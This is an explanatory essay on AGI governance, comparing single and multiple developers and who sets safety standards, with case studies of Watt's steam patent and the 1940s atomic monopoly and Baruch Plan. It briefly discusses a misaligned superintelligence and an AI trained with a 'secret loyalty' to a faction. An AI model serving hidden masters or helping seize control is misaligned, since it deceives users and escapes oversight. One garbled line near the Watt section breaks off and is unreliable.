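# Whether one developer or several parties should control a transformative technology and set its safety standards

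## Who builds a technology and who sets its safety rules

A transformative technology is one that can reshape economies or shift the balance of military power, as the steam engine and atomic energy did. Many researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, to be transformative too. The developer is whoever builds the technology, which could be a company, a government, a group of governments or many competing firms. Safety standards are the rules about what a developer must test, secure or withhold before it builds further or releases anything. The developer or another party may set them.

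The number of developers building a technology does not determine who sets its safety rules. The two questions are easy to confuse because people who want a single AGI project often want it for the sake of safety. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposed that companies open to investors worldwide should develop AGI. He noted that ownership and control were only half of AGI governance, and that the other half was the rules governments impose on the AGI sector. Bostrom took no side on whether there should be one such company or several, and in either case the host government would set the standards.

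So there are at least four possibilities:

| | Developers set their own standards | Someone outside sets the standards |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | A monopoly that answers to nobody | A single company that a government can order to stop |
| Several developers | Each firm writes and polices its own safety policy | Every firm needs a public body's approval for its next model |

One developer can build a technology while another party sets its safety rules. In Bostrom's example of a single company, "AGI Corp", the United States could block products it thought unsafe, or halt work on more advanced models until the company met certain standards. A single developer that set its own rules would be close to the worst version of a single project in Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024): a monopoly that gives unchecked power to a small group who also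 have great influence in the US government. The same note suggests an arrangement in which several developers would need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI.

A government project is harder to place because the state is usually the outside rule-maker. When the state is the builder, that role has to fall to a legislature, a court or another country. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, had little outside control of this kind. As Bostrom notes, only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it after President Roosevelt's death. The project therefore belongs at the top left, although it was publicly owned.

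It should also be clear where "one developer" would be the only one. Forethought asked about a single *Western* project, with China still building its own. None of the designs Bostrom compared would produce a worldwide monopoly unless states agreed, or were forced, to give up their own projects.

### Five arrangements

Most real cases and serious proposals come close to one of these:

- One company builds the technology. It may hold a patent, buy up its rivals or have a licence that nobody else can get. In the single-company version of Bostrom's proposal, the US government could waive antitrust enforcement and restrict competitors' access to advanced chips.
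- One state builds it, as in proposals for a "Manhattan Project for AGI".
- Several states build it in a joint international project. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) offers another, the organisation that governments founded to establish and own a global satellite communications network, on the grounds that AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses.
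- Several firms build it separately and agree among themselves on standards. The agreement is only as strong as each firm's wish to stay in it.
- Several firms build it and public law binds all of them, so that a legislature or regulator writes the standards and can punish a breach.

Development can also be split between a central project and private companies. Forethought sketched a central project that would do only safety testing and pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. It would then have to share models close to its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Whether this counts as one developer or many depends on whether "building" includes adapting the models.

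The people who work on a project are not necessarily the people who decide what it does, and one developer can have millions of owners. In Bostrom's AGI Corp, for example, anyone in the world might buy ordinary shares, while founders might get shares with a thousand votes each.

### From a head start to a singleton

Much of the case for and against a single developer turns on how much being first is worth. Three concepts describe progressively larger prizes.

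A first-mover advantage, the benefit a developer gains from reaching a capability before its rivals, can be large for the developer but have little effect on the rest of the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of Thomas Edison, who arguably won the race for electricity and got rich without changing the overall balance of power. Today every developed country has electricity.

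A decisive strategic advantage is much stronger. Bostrom introduced the term in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) summarizes Bostrom's argument for why a modest lead might be enough. In the historical cases Bostrom considered, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The effect of such a lead depends on how much the leader can do in that time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI capability doubles every month. A rival three months behind then has an eighth of the leader's capability. If capability doubles every week, the same rival has less than one eight-thousandth. Bostrom claimed that progress might speed up so sharply near the end that a project starting just behind the leader would still be far inferior when the leader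 reached superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability).

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in a guest contribution to Grace's post. Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread, because a small group with a technical lead still makes further progress more slowly than everyone else combined, and because selling or leasing an invention normally pays better than hoarding it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The team would then match a ten-trillion-dollar effort, which Christiano added in the comments is still a modest fraction of world output. Christiano thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. The disagreement is about how fast AI will progress, and anyone who expects slow, visible progress has much less reason to expect a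 decisive strategic advantage.

The holder of such an advantage could use it to create a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a self-enforcing moral code that everyone adopted. A singleton could contain many kinds of people and groups pursuing different goals, as a liberal state does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

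A singleton, a decisive strategic advantage and a sole AGI developer can exist separately. Nations could form a singleton by agreement, with none of them in the lead, and Bostrom thought that one created in advance might share its benefits more fairly than one imposed by a winner. A developer with a decisive strategic advantage might choose not to use it. A sole AGI developer would not be a singleton if a government could shut it down, because the developer would not be the highest decision-maker.

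### The arguments for a single developer

How strong each argument seems depends partly on what sort of technology AGI is. Bostrom wrote that if it resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, the natural presumption favours competition, which tends to bring faster progress and better value for customers. If it carries dangers of its own, above all a misaligned superintelligence (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend), safe development may require closer coordination than a market allows.

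One argument is that a secure lead leaves time for safety. At some critical level of capability, the leading developer would stop or slow down while its researchers built and tested further safeguards. A three-month pause would lose the lead to a rival two weeks behind, perhaps one that is less careful, but would use up only a small part of a two-year lead. The argument assumes that the lead is secure, which it is not if a competitor can steal the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever has them to run it) or speeds up in response, as Forethought thought China might if the United States merged its projects. It also assumes that the leader would spend the time on safety, but a project founded to beat China could find it politically harder to pause, however far ahead it was.

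A second argument for a single developer is that merging rivals removes the pressure to rush. Competition can become a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety to avoid falling behind, even if all of them would prefer to go slower. A merger solves this only if it includes the rivals that matter. A single Western project would still compete with China, and teams inside it could race one another. The argument also depends on rivalry doing more harm than good, and formal models of racing try to determine whether it does. Forethought describes a possible race to the top, in which developers scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, and build safer products to the extent that customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

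The remaining argument is that one body is easier to inspect than ten, because an inspector has one staff and one set of records to follow, and easier to secure, because fewer security systems can fail. *Superintelligence*, as Grace summarises it, also suggests that very large projects might be easy to monitor, while small ones designed for secrecy from the outset would be hard to trace. The argument therefore holds only if there is no hidden second project and the inspector has the power to make the first one obey. The security benefit also depends on scale, because a merged project could have more people and buildings to protect than the separate ones combined, and it would be a more tempting target.

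### The arguments against

The most obvious objection to a single developer is unchecked power. Forethought identified several ways a single Western project would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any one of several competing projects would, and no rival to constrain it. It would have less reason to sell its best systems widely, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI relative to the project. It would probably also be more closely tied to the US government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. At the extreme, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control. Owen Cotton-Barratt raised a related worry about a dominant AGI project in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*.

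The objection to a single project assumes that good design cannot limit the project's power. A charter could require it to share access, publish its risk analyses and stay out of political lobbying. Forethought replied that such limits would be easier to reverse than competitive pressure, because they would be a matter of policy, while a firm with competitors has to satisfy customers to survive. The objection also assumes that several developers would divide power. If a few companies and their government would end up with most of it anyway, a merger would add less to the concentration of power.

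Another objection is that one developer's error reaches everyone. Bostrom wrote that under a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, "all the eggs are in one basket." When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, other states can overtake it, some of its people can leave, better technology can filter in from abroad, and reformers can copy more successful societies. These remedies are unavailable under a bad singleton because there are no societies outside it. The same reasoning applies to a sole developer whose models run in every hospital, bank and army.

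Having several developers protects against the mistakes of any one of them only under two conditions. First, the developers must make different mistakes, which they may not do if they copy one another's methods. Second, the mistakes must be survivable, so that the systems that still work properly can contain or replace the faulty one. If a single failure could be fatal everywhere, each additional developer increases the chance of such a failure.

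Finally, Forethought argued that a single project would leave fewer actors with both the technical expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Its most serious example was a secret loyalty, where someone inside the project trains an AI that appears to serve everyone but actually serves a particular person or faction. A rival laboratory would have the skills to detect this and a commercial reason to announce it. This argument depends on the necessary expertise surviving mainly among people who build such systems. If regulators, auditors or universities could keep enough skilled staff and get enough access, losing the rivals would matter less.

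### The state of the field in late 2026

With AGI in prospect, these arguments bear on decisions that companies and governments are making now, and AI developers' leads over one another are short. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped its index of model capabilities for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the two companies the same model score, 174, at the end of November 2026.

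Chinese developers are further behind, though not by much. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Epoch AI also estimates that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long these models took to match scores that proprietary frontier models had already reached. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

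A developer that stopped for six months to work on safeguards could expect at least one competitor to pass it, unless its competitors stopped too. Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that in August 2026 there was no formal agreement to pause or slow down. The White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test such models across the industry, and other AI leaders had endorsed the idea.

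## The Watt steam engine: one firm's patent and what followed

From 1769 to 1800, James Watt's patent covered the most important improvement to the steam engine of its day. For most of that time one firm, Watt's partnership with the Birmingham industrialist Matthew Boulton, decided who could use it. Watt also believed that high-pressure steam engines were too dangerous. This is an early case of a company controlling a transformative technology while its founder held strong views on safety. After the patent expired, other people built high-pressure engines, some of which exploded, and governments and engineers eventually wrote rules for them.

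### The separate condenser and its price

Before Watt, most steam engines followed a design that Thomas Newcomen developed in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the vacuum. The cylinder then had to be reheated for the next stroke, which wasted a great deal of coal. Watt condensed the steam in a separate chamber so the cylinder could stay hot.

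Engineers measured an engine's efficiency by its "duty", the pounds of water it could raise one foot on a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. According to Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, an improved Newcomen engine of 1772 had a duty of about 9.5 million. Watt's engines reached 18 million and later 26 million. The savings mattered most to the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, which had to bring their coal from Wales by sea. The firm put up 49 pumping engines there between 1777 and 1801.

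Watt obtained the patent in January 1769 for the usual fourteen years. He then told Parliament that he needed more money to develop the engine, and a private Act of 1775 extended his rights to 1800. Johnson (2016), in *The Myth of Mr Burke and Mr Watt*, found that the statesman Edmund Burke opposed the bill, most likely for the sake of his Bristol constituents. In the popular story, Burke fought the bill on principle and lost the vote, but Johnson found no record of a speech and no counted vote. The Commons rejected an amendment that would have obliged Watt to let others use the invention, a sort of compulsory licence. The amendment was probably Parliament's best chance to limit the monopoly without abolishing it.

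Boulton and Watt supplied drawings, supervision and some key parts at cost, and made their profit from royalties. A mine paid them a third of what it saved on fuel compared with a Newcomen engine. On the duty figures above, a mine that burned £900 of coal a year with a Newcomen engine would burn about £330 with a Watt engine, and would owe the firm about £190 of the £570 it saved.

Mine owners liked these terms at first but came to resent them. They owed the largest payments for the wet winter months, when the mines produced least. Nuvolari also reports that the firm refused to license its invention to Cornish engineers who had improvements of their own. Some owners installed "pirate" engines and challenged the patent in court. The judges upheld it in 1799, a year before it expired. After that the Cornish mines ordered no more engines from Boulton and Watt.

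### Why Watt opposed high-pressure steam

In an engine that relies on a vacuum, the pressure on the piston cannot be much more than that of the atmosphere, about 15 pounds per square inch. Steam at 60 pounds above atmospheric pressure pushes about four times as hard, so a piston with a quarter of the area can deliver the same force. A high-pressure engine also needs no condenser, because it can release the used steam into the air. It can therefore be small enough to drive a carriage or a boat.

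*High-Pressure, Part I* (2022), a history of early steamboats, explains that boilers holding high-pressure steam were apt to burst and throw out metal and scalding steam. Watt discouraged the use of high pressure at every opportunity. Some people have attributed this to a wish to protect his business, though high-pressure boilers did go on to kill many people in the nineteenth century. He may have wanted both to prevent accidents and to protect his business, and either motive would have led him to give the same advice.

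Richard Trevithick, a young Cornish engineer, had sided with Watt's rivals in a series of legal battles from 1792. According to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history, he was building models of high-pressure engines by about 1796. They discharged their steam through a chimney, which avoided the condenser and any infringement of Watt's patent. In 1802 he designed an engine for the Coalbrookdale ironworks whose boiler produced steam at 60 to 145 pounds per square inch. Earlier engines ran at five to ten pounds, according to EBSCO's reference article on Trevithick. Oliver Evans was working separately on the same kind of engine in Philadelphia, and in 1805 he used one to drive a steam dredger. Light high-pressure engines later became standard on Ohio and Mississippi riverboats.

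The first well-known accident came as early as 1803, when one of Trevithick's boilers exploded at Greenwich, near London, and killed four men. Someone had fastened down its safety valve. Trevithick complained that Boulton and Watt were spreading distorted accounts of the explosion in newspapers and private letters. Even without its patent, the firm could still use safety as an argument against a competitor. According to a letter Trevithick wrote late in life, Watt told an eminent scientist that Trevithick "deserved hanging" for bringing the high-pressure engine into use. *Richard Trevithick*, a short biography from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, quotes the letter.

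Trevithick proposed enclosing the safety valve so that nobody could tamper with it, as someone had at Greenwich. He also drilled a hole in the boiler and plugged it with lead. If the water fell too low, the lead melted and let the steam escape before the boiler could run dry.

### Cornish engines and open reporting

Nuvolari describes the decade after the patent expired as a slack one in Cornwall, when mine owners enjoyed their freedom from royalties and neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly journal, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, to spread good practice and encourage engineers to compete. It published the design, operating methods and duty of the pumping engines at work in the county. The following year Trevithick built a high-pressure pumping engine that kept Watt's condenser. This engine, which he did not patent, became the basic Cornish design.

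Efficiency then rose for more than thirty years. William Pole, an engineer who wrote a treatise on these engines in 1844, reported that since 1821 the average duty had risen from 28 million to over 50 million. The duty of the best engines had risen from 47 million to over 100 million, about four times what Watt had achieved. Pole found it hard to say who had made each improvement because the improvements were so small.

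Nuvolari argues that competitors gave away their results partly because investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Mines also hired engineers one job at a time, and a good figure in the *Reporter* was an engineer's best advertisement. Bad memories of Boulton and Watt also played a part. Nuvolari's later paper on the journal, *Data for engineering design*, found that Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from about 9 percent before 1813 to under 1 percent in the next four decades, even though its engineers led the field in that period. When one of them, Arthur Woolf, tried to charge royalties as Watt had, most mine owners waited for the patent to run out.

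The published figures also contradicted the accepted theory of heat, which was wrong. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer calculated from that theory that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, and concluded that the Cornish reports must be exaggerated. In the northern textile towns, where coal was cheaper, most manufacturers kept to low-pressure engines until at least the late 1840s. William Fairbairn, a leading Manchester engineer, recalled contending for years with their fear of high pressure.

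### Did the patent hold back high-pressure engines?

Boldrin and Levine (2008) make the best-known case against Watt in *Against Intellectual Monopoly*. They argue that his patent blocked the high-pressure engine and may have delayed the industrial revolution by a decade or two. Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while the patent was in force, and more than 4,000 a year in the thirty years after it. Fuel efficiency changed little under the patent, then rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835. Their main example of a blocked rival is Jonathan Hornblower, whose engine passed the steam through two cylinders in turn but also needed something like Watt's condenser.

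The economists George Selgin and John Turner have disputed this account since it first appeared in a lecture. In *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006), they called it a distorted summary of the historical record. They accept that high-pressure engines developed only after 1800, but in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (2011), they attribute the delay to other causes, including a widespread belief that such engines were too risky. They add that the patent may even have sped up the development of these engines, since it gave Trevithick a reason to build one without a condenser.

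Part of the disagreement is about what the patent covered. Nuvolari reads it as covering every engine that used steam as its "working substance", and concludes that it was highly damaging to innovation. On that reading, Trevithick's engine would have infringed it. Langlois (2010), in *Intellectual Steam*, summarises Selgin and Turner's narrower reading, that English law did not allow patents on general ideas and so protected only Watt's particular condenser. Langlois found them persuasive, though he thought Boulton and Watt might still have influenced the engineers of the day, who doubted that high pressure was economical and feared its dangers.

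Historians also disagree about how the firm treated its rivals. *The British patent system during the Industrial Revolution, 1700-1852* (Bottomley, 2016) reports that Boulton and Watt built fewer than a quarter of the steam engines put up in Britain during the patent term. Hornblower's engines worked poorly until the 1790s, and the firm mostly ignored them. Once they worked well, it collected royalties from their users and did not try to stop them. *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?* (Bottomley, 2021) describes the partners as reluctant litigators who were ultimately willing to license. That description is hard to reconcile with Nuvolari's account of refused licences, unless the firm changed its policy over time.

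I̶n̶ the timing, there are two problems for Boldrin and Levine.

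## Atomic energy: the American monopoly and the Baruch Plan, 1945–1949

In August 1945 the United States was the only country that could build an atomic bomb. Unlike Watt's monopoly, which rested on a patent with a known expiry date, this one had no fixed end, and official guesses about how long it would last ranged from three or four years to twenty.

The US government had three broad choices. It could try to keep its monopoly by guarding its secrets and its access to uranium, hand the technology to an international body, or accept that other countries would build bombs too and race to stay ahead of them. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the government ended up doing all three at once, negotiating over international control while building more bombs and secretly trying to corner the world's high-grade uranium.

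The case for sharing control of atomic energy was made before the bomb was built. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to open talks with the Soviet Union, because he expected an arms race after the war. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders declared that no single nation could have a monopoly on atomic weapons. Stalin agreed the next month to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, which the General Assembly created in January 1946. The United States then needed a plan to present to the commission.

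### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee responsible for the plan, and it gave most of the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory, was the only physicist among them. The consultants' report of March 1946 made an early and unusually complete argument that a single developer is easier to police.

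Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, concluded unanimously that the scheme most people had in mind, a ban on atomic weapons checked by inspectors, would fail. Most of the steps a country takes to produce nuclear electricity, such as mining uranium and making reactor fuel, also lead to a bomb. If a treaty banned only the bomb, each country could lawfully own nearly everything it needed to make one, so inspectors would have to work out what a government meant to do with its plants.

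The consultants also doubted that anyone could staff such a system. They cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, a factory that separates uranium-235, the explosive part of uranium, from the rest. The inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. Able engineers would not want the job, and inspectors who built nothing themselves would soon know less than the people they were trying to catch. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

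The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own and run all dangerous atomic activities. An activity was dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. No country could lawfully carry out these activities itself. An inspector who found a uranium mine that the Authority did not run would not need to ask what the ore was for, because the mine itself would be a "red light".

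This depended on uranium. Nobody could make a bomb without it, and geologists believed that rich deposits formed only under special conditions. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

Countries and private firms would keep the safe activities under licence, including medical and scientific uses of radioactive material, small research reactors and some power stations. The consultants wanted the monopoly to be no bigger than security required, but it would still have been large. Safe power stations needed fuel that only dangerous reactors could make, and those reactors would generate about as much power as the safe stations did. The Authority would therefore have owned roughly half of all nuclear power.

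The Authority would also do its own research, even on explosives, so that it could recognise new dangers. It could not defend its plants against the countries they stood in, so the consultants relied on spreading them among the nations to keep a balance. If one country seized the plants on its soil, other countries would have similar plants on theirs.

### How much simpler enforcement would have been

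The argument about ownership is sound for plants that have been found, because it is easier to establish that a plant exists than to establish what its owner intends. But the Authority would still have had to search the Soviet Union for hidden mines and factories, and the Soviet government was very reluctant to let foreigners inspect its territory.

The consultants replied that a secret programme from mine to bomb would be too big to hide. The Soviet programme of the next few years is some evidence against this, because it was enormous and Washington knew little about it. However, it is not a fair test of the plan, because the Americans had no right to send geologists and engineers into the Soviet Union, as the Authority would have had.

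The line between safe and dangerous activities depended on "denaturing", adding something to plutonium or uranium-235 so that it would still work in a reactor but not in a bomb. The State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) records that denaturing raised so many questions that General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, called the project's leading scientists together to review it. Zaidi and Dafoe write that denaturing of the kind the plan required is not technically possible. Without it, the Authority would have had to run most power stations itself or go back to inspecting national ones, the system the consultants had rejected.

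Even if the Authority had caught a violator, it would have had no army to stop it, so other countries would have had to respond. The plan assumed that they could take over the plants on their own territory and prepare for atomic war. As the single developer, the Authority would therefore have depended, as a last resort, on several states that could each build a bomb fairly quickly.

### Baruch's changes

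President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch kept the Authority but changed its terms. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. He also wanted to remove the veto in such cases. The United Nations Charter allowed any of the five permanent members of the Security Council to block a penalty, including one against itself.

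Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real penalty for a great power would have been war, and other countries could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. If so, Baruch was demanding that the Soviet Union give up a good deal of pride and legal protection, even though the United States would gain very little from it.

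The other dispute was over when the United States would give up its bombs. Baruch offered to stop making them and dispose of the existing ones only after a system of control was working and the penalties were in place. Acheson's committee had already told the secretary of state that the plan did not require the United States to stop production at the outset, though Baruch often gets the blame for the delay.

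Zaidi and Dafoe object more to Baruch's first stage, a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, for which the United States would give up little in return. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the Americans could learn what they wanted and then withdraw. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, made the same complaint to Truman at the time, saying that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its scientific progress and its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. This, too, was only partly Baruch's doing, because the consultants had made control of raw materials the Authority's first job.

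### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every country would first promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any it had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States would have had to disarm, since no other country had atomic weapons. Governments would punish violators under their own laws. The Security Council would oversee the arrangement, and its permanent members would keep their veto.

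In July Gromyko told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. The Soviet position softened a little that autumn. A scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, though still within the Security Council system. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* gives this account, drawing on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov.

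On 30 December 1946 the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A cable that day from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), listed Gromyko's objections: the report did not place the control system within the Security Council, its proposals on the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter, and a ban on atomic weapons should come first. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

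### Why the plan failed

One explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure is that the American terms were unfair. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how AI researchers use this history, Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement the American position. On this view, a fairer offer might have succeeded.

The main difficulty for this explanation is that in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. This is one man's recollection, and historians still have far fewer Soviet records than American ones, but his account fits what the Soviet government was doing at the time.

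The American government was hardly more willing. Its army was shrinking, and many officials saw the bomb as the only way to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe report that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and, like Moscow, was negotiating for propaganda.

Inspection also posed a problem that better drafting and more goodwill would not have solved. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb the Soviet programme, so Stalin would not have accepted them. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was overdetermined, meaning that any of several causes would probably have been enough. I doubt the original consultants' plan would have avoided the inspection problem, since their Authority also needed access to Soviet territory.

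A single international developer might be easier to police, but creating one requires the leading country to give up its advantage and its rival to end its secrecy, and neither wants to act first.

### Four years alone

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, made the best forecast of how long the monopoly would last. In September 1944 they predicted that another country could catch up with the United States and Britain within three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Acheson's consultants expected the situation to change profoundly in five to twenty years. The American war plan Pincher assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

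The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Forecasters who had expected it to take longer believed that Soviet industry was backward and short of good uranium. Groves compared the Soviet Union to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile. Bush and Conant put more weight on the fact that scientists everywhere already knew the basic physics.

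Espionage helped the Soviet programme. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to the Manhattan Project with the British team, passed information to the Soviets, and Stalin decided to copy the American method. The American government also made some information public in August 1945, when it published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had worked. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. Groves had supported publication because he thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets.

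How much time this saved is uncertain. The consultants guessed in 1946 that American theoretical knowledge might save a rival a year or so, or perhaps nothing significant, but Fuchs and other spies supplied more than theory. The Soviets also needed factories, uranium and people who could understand the stolen designs. In 1946 their engineers were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor. Espionage probably explains part of the gap between the forecasts and the result, and the forecasters' underestimate of Soviet industry explains another part.

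Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. Several American generals favoured a preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten one. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why it did not happen:

- The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and had trouble assembling and delivering them.
- Its planners did not know where many of the targets were.
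- The Soviet army would probably have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year.
- The American public was tired of war, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack was against the country's principles.
- Officials who expected the monopoly to last saw no hurry.

The bomb was not much use as a threat either. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, became more willing to share control in late 1945 after he found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets.

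A four-year monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world gave the United States a first-mover advantage, but not nearly a decisive strategic advantage. This is evidence against assuming that whoever develops a technology first will end up in charge. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument, which concerns a technology that improves very quickly once it reaches a certain level. The Americans could make only a few bombs a year at first. The outcome might have been different if they had had several hundred bombs in 1947, or a more ruthless government.

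### State control at home, inspection abroad

While Baruch negotiated, Congress was deciding who would control atomic energy inside the United States. The army backed one bill, but most rank-and-file atomic scientists opposed it because they wanted civilians in charge. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, separate from the United Nations body of the same name. The government owned the material for bombs and the plants that made it. The commission ran the weapons programme and also regulated the field, so the developer set its own safety standards, with Congress as the main outside check.

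The domestic fight over civilian control also hurt the international plan. Zaidi and Dafoe quote the historian Barton Bernstein, who found that American scientists spent far more energy on that fight in 1946 than on examining the proposals for international control. The scientists were the plan's most important supporters and might otherwise have noticed more of its problems.

Other countries went on building their own programmes. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but does not own them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries kept their weapons, and the other members promised not to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspection.

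This is close to the system that Acheson's consultants said could not work, and it has lasted for more than half a century. But the consultants had a harder task in mind, which was to assure the great powers that none of them had a bomb. Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021) explains that people in the 1940s and 1950s saw the spread of weapons to new countries and the growth of existing arsenals as closely related problems. The treaty's inspections deal mainly with the spread, and the arsenals grew to many thousands of weapons.

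Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that a powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. That seems right about what governments will agree to, but whether partial enforcement is enough depends on how much harm the programmes it doesn't stop can do.

### The limits of the nuclear analogy

Supporters of a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and supporters of a joint international project both look back to this period. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks analysts have neglected three parts of the comparison: who has command, how safety works, and what it means to call AI development a Manhattan Project.

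An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model. In her discussion of command, Gibbons accepts that this comparison is a useful warning about giving one person so much responsibility. But the analogy breaks down because a nuclear weapon does harm when its owner uses it, while a released model does harm later, when some of its many users use it maliciously.

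The Atomic Development Authority has a serious limitation as a model for controlling AGI. The consultants could concentrate on mines and plants because a country without bomb material could not make a bomb. But a sole AGI developer that sold access to millions of people would still have to worry about what they did with it, so a monopoly on building AGI would solve less of the problem.

Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences between AI and nuclear technology. Private companies lead AI development, AI already has uses across the economy, and its barriers to entry are lower. AI programmes are also harder to verify than nuclear ones. A country gains little from more bombs once it can retaliate after any attack, but nobody knows of a similar point for AI capability.

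These differences matter much less for the negotiations than for the Authority's design. American officials overestimated their lead, and each side feared that it would make its concessions first and get nothing in return. Governments bargaining over AI could easily make the same mistake and have the same fear, since neither had much to do with uranium.

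## Race models: is one developer safer than several?

The governments that negotiated over atomic energy each feared that restraint would give the other side an advantage. Economists and philosophers have since built mathematical models of AI races driven by the same fear, which show how the risk of disaster changes with the number of developers. In most of these models, adding a second developer raises the risk a great deal. The results differ on how a third or fourth developer changes the risk, and on whether rivals can hold back without merging.

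### Trading safety for speed

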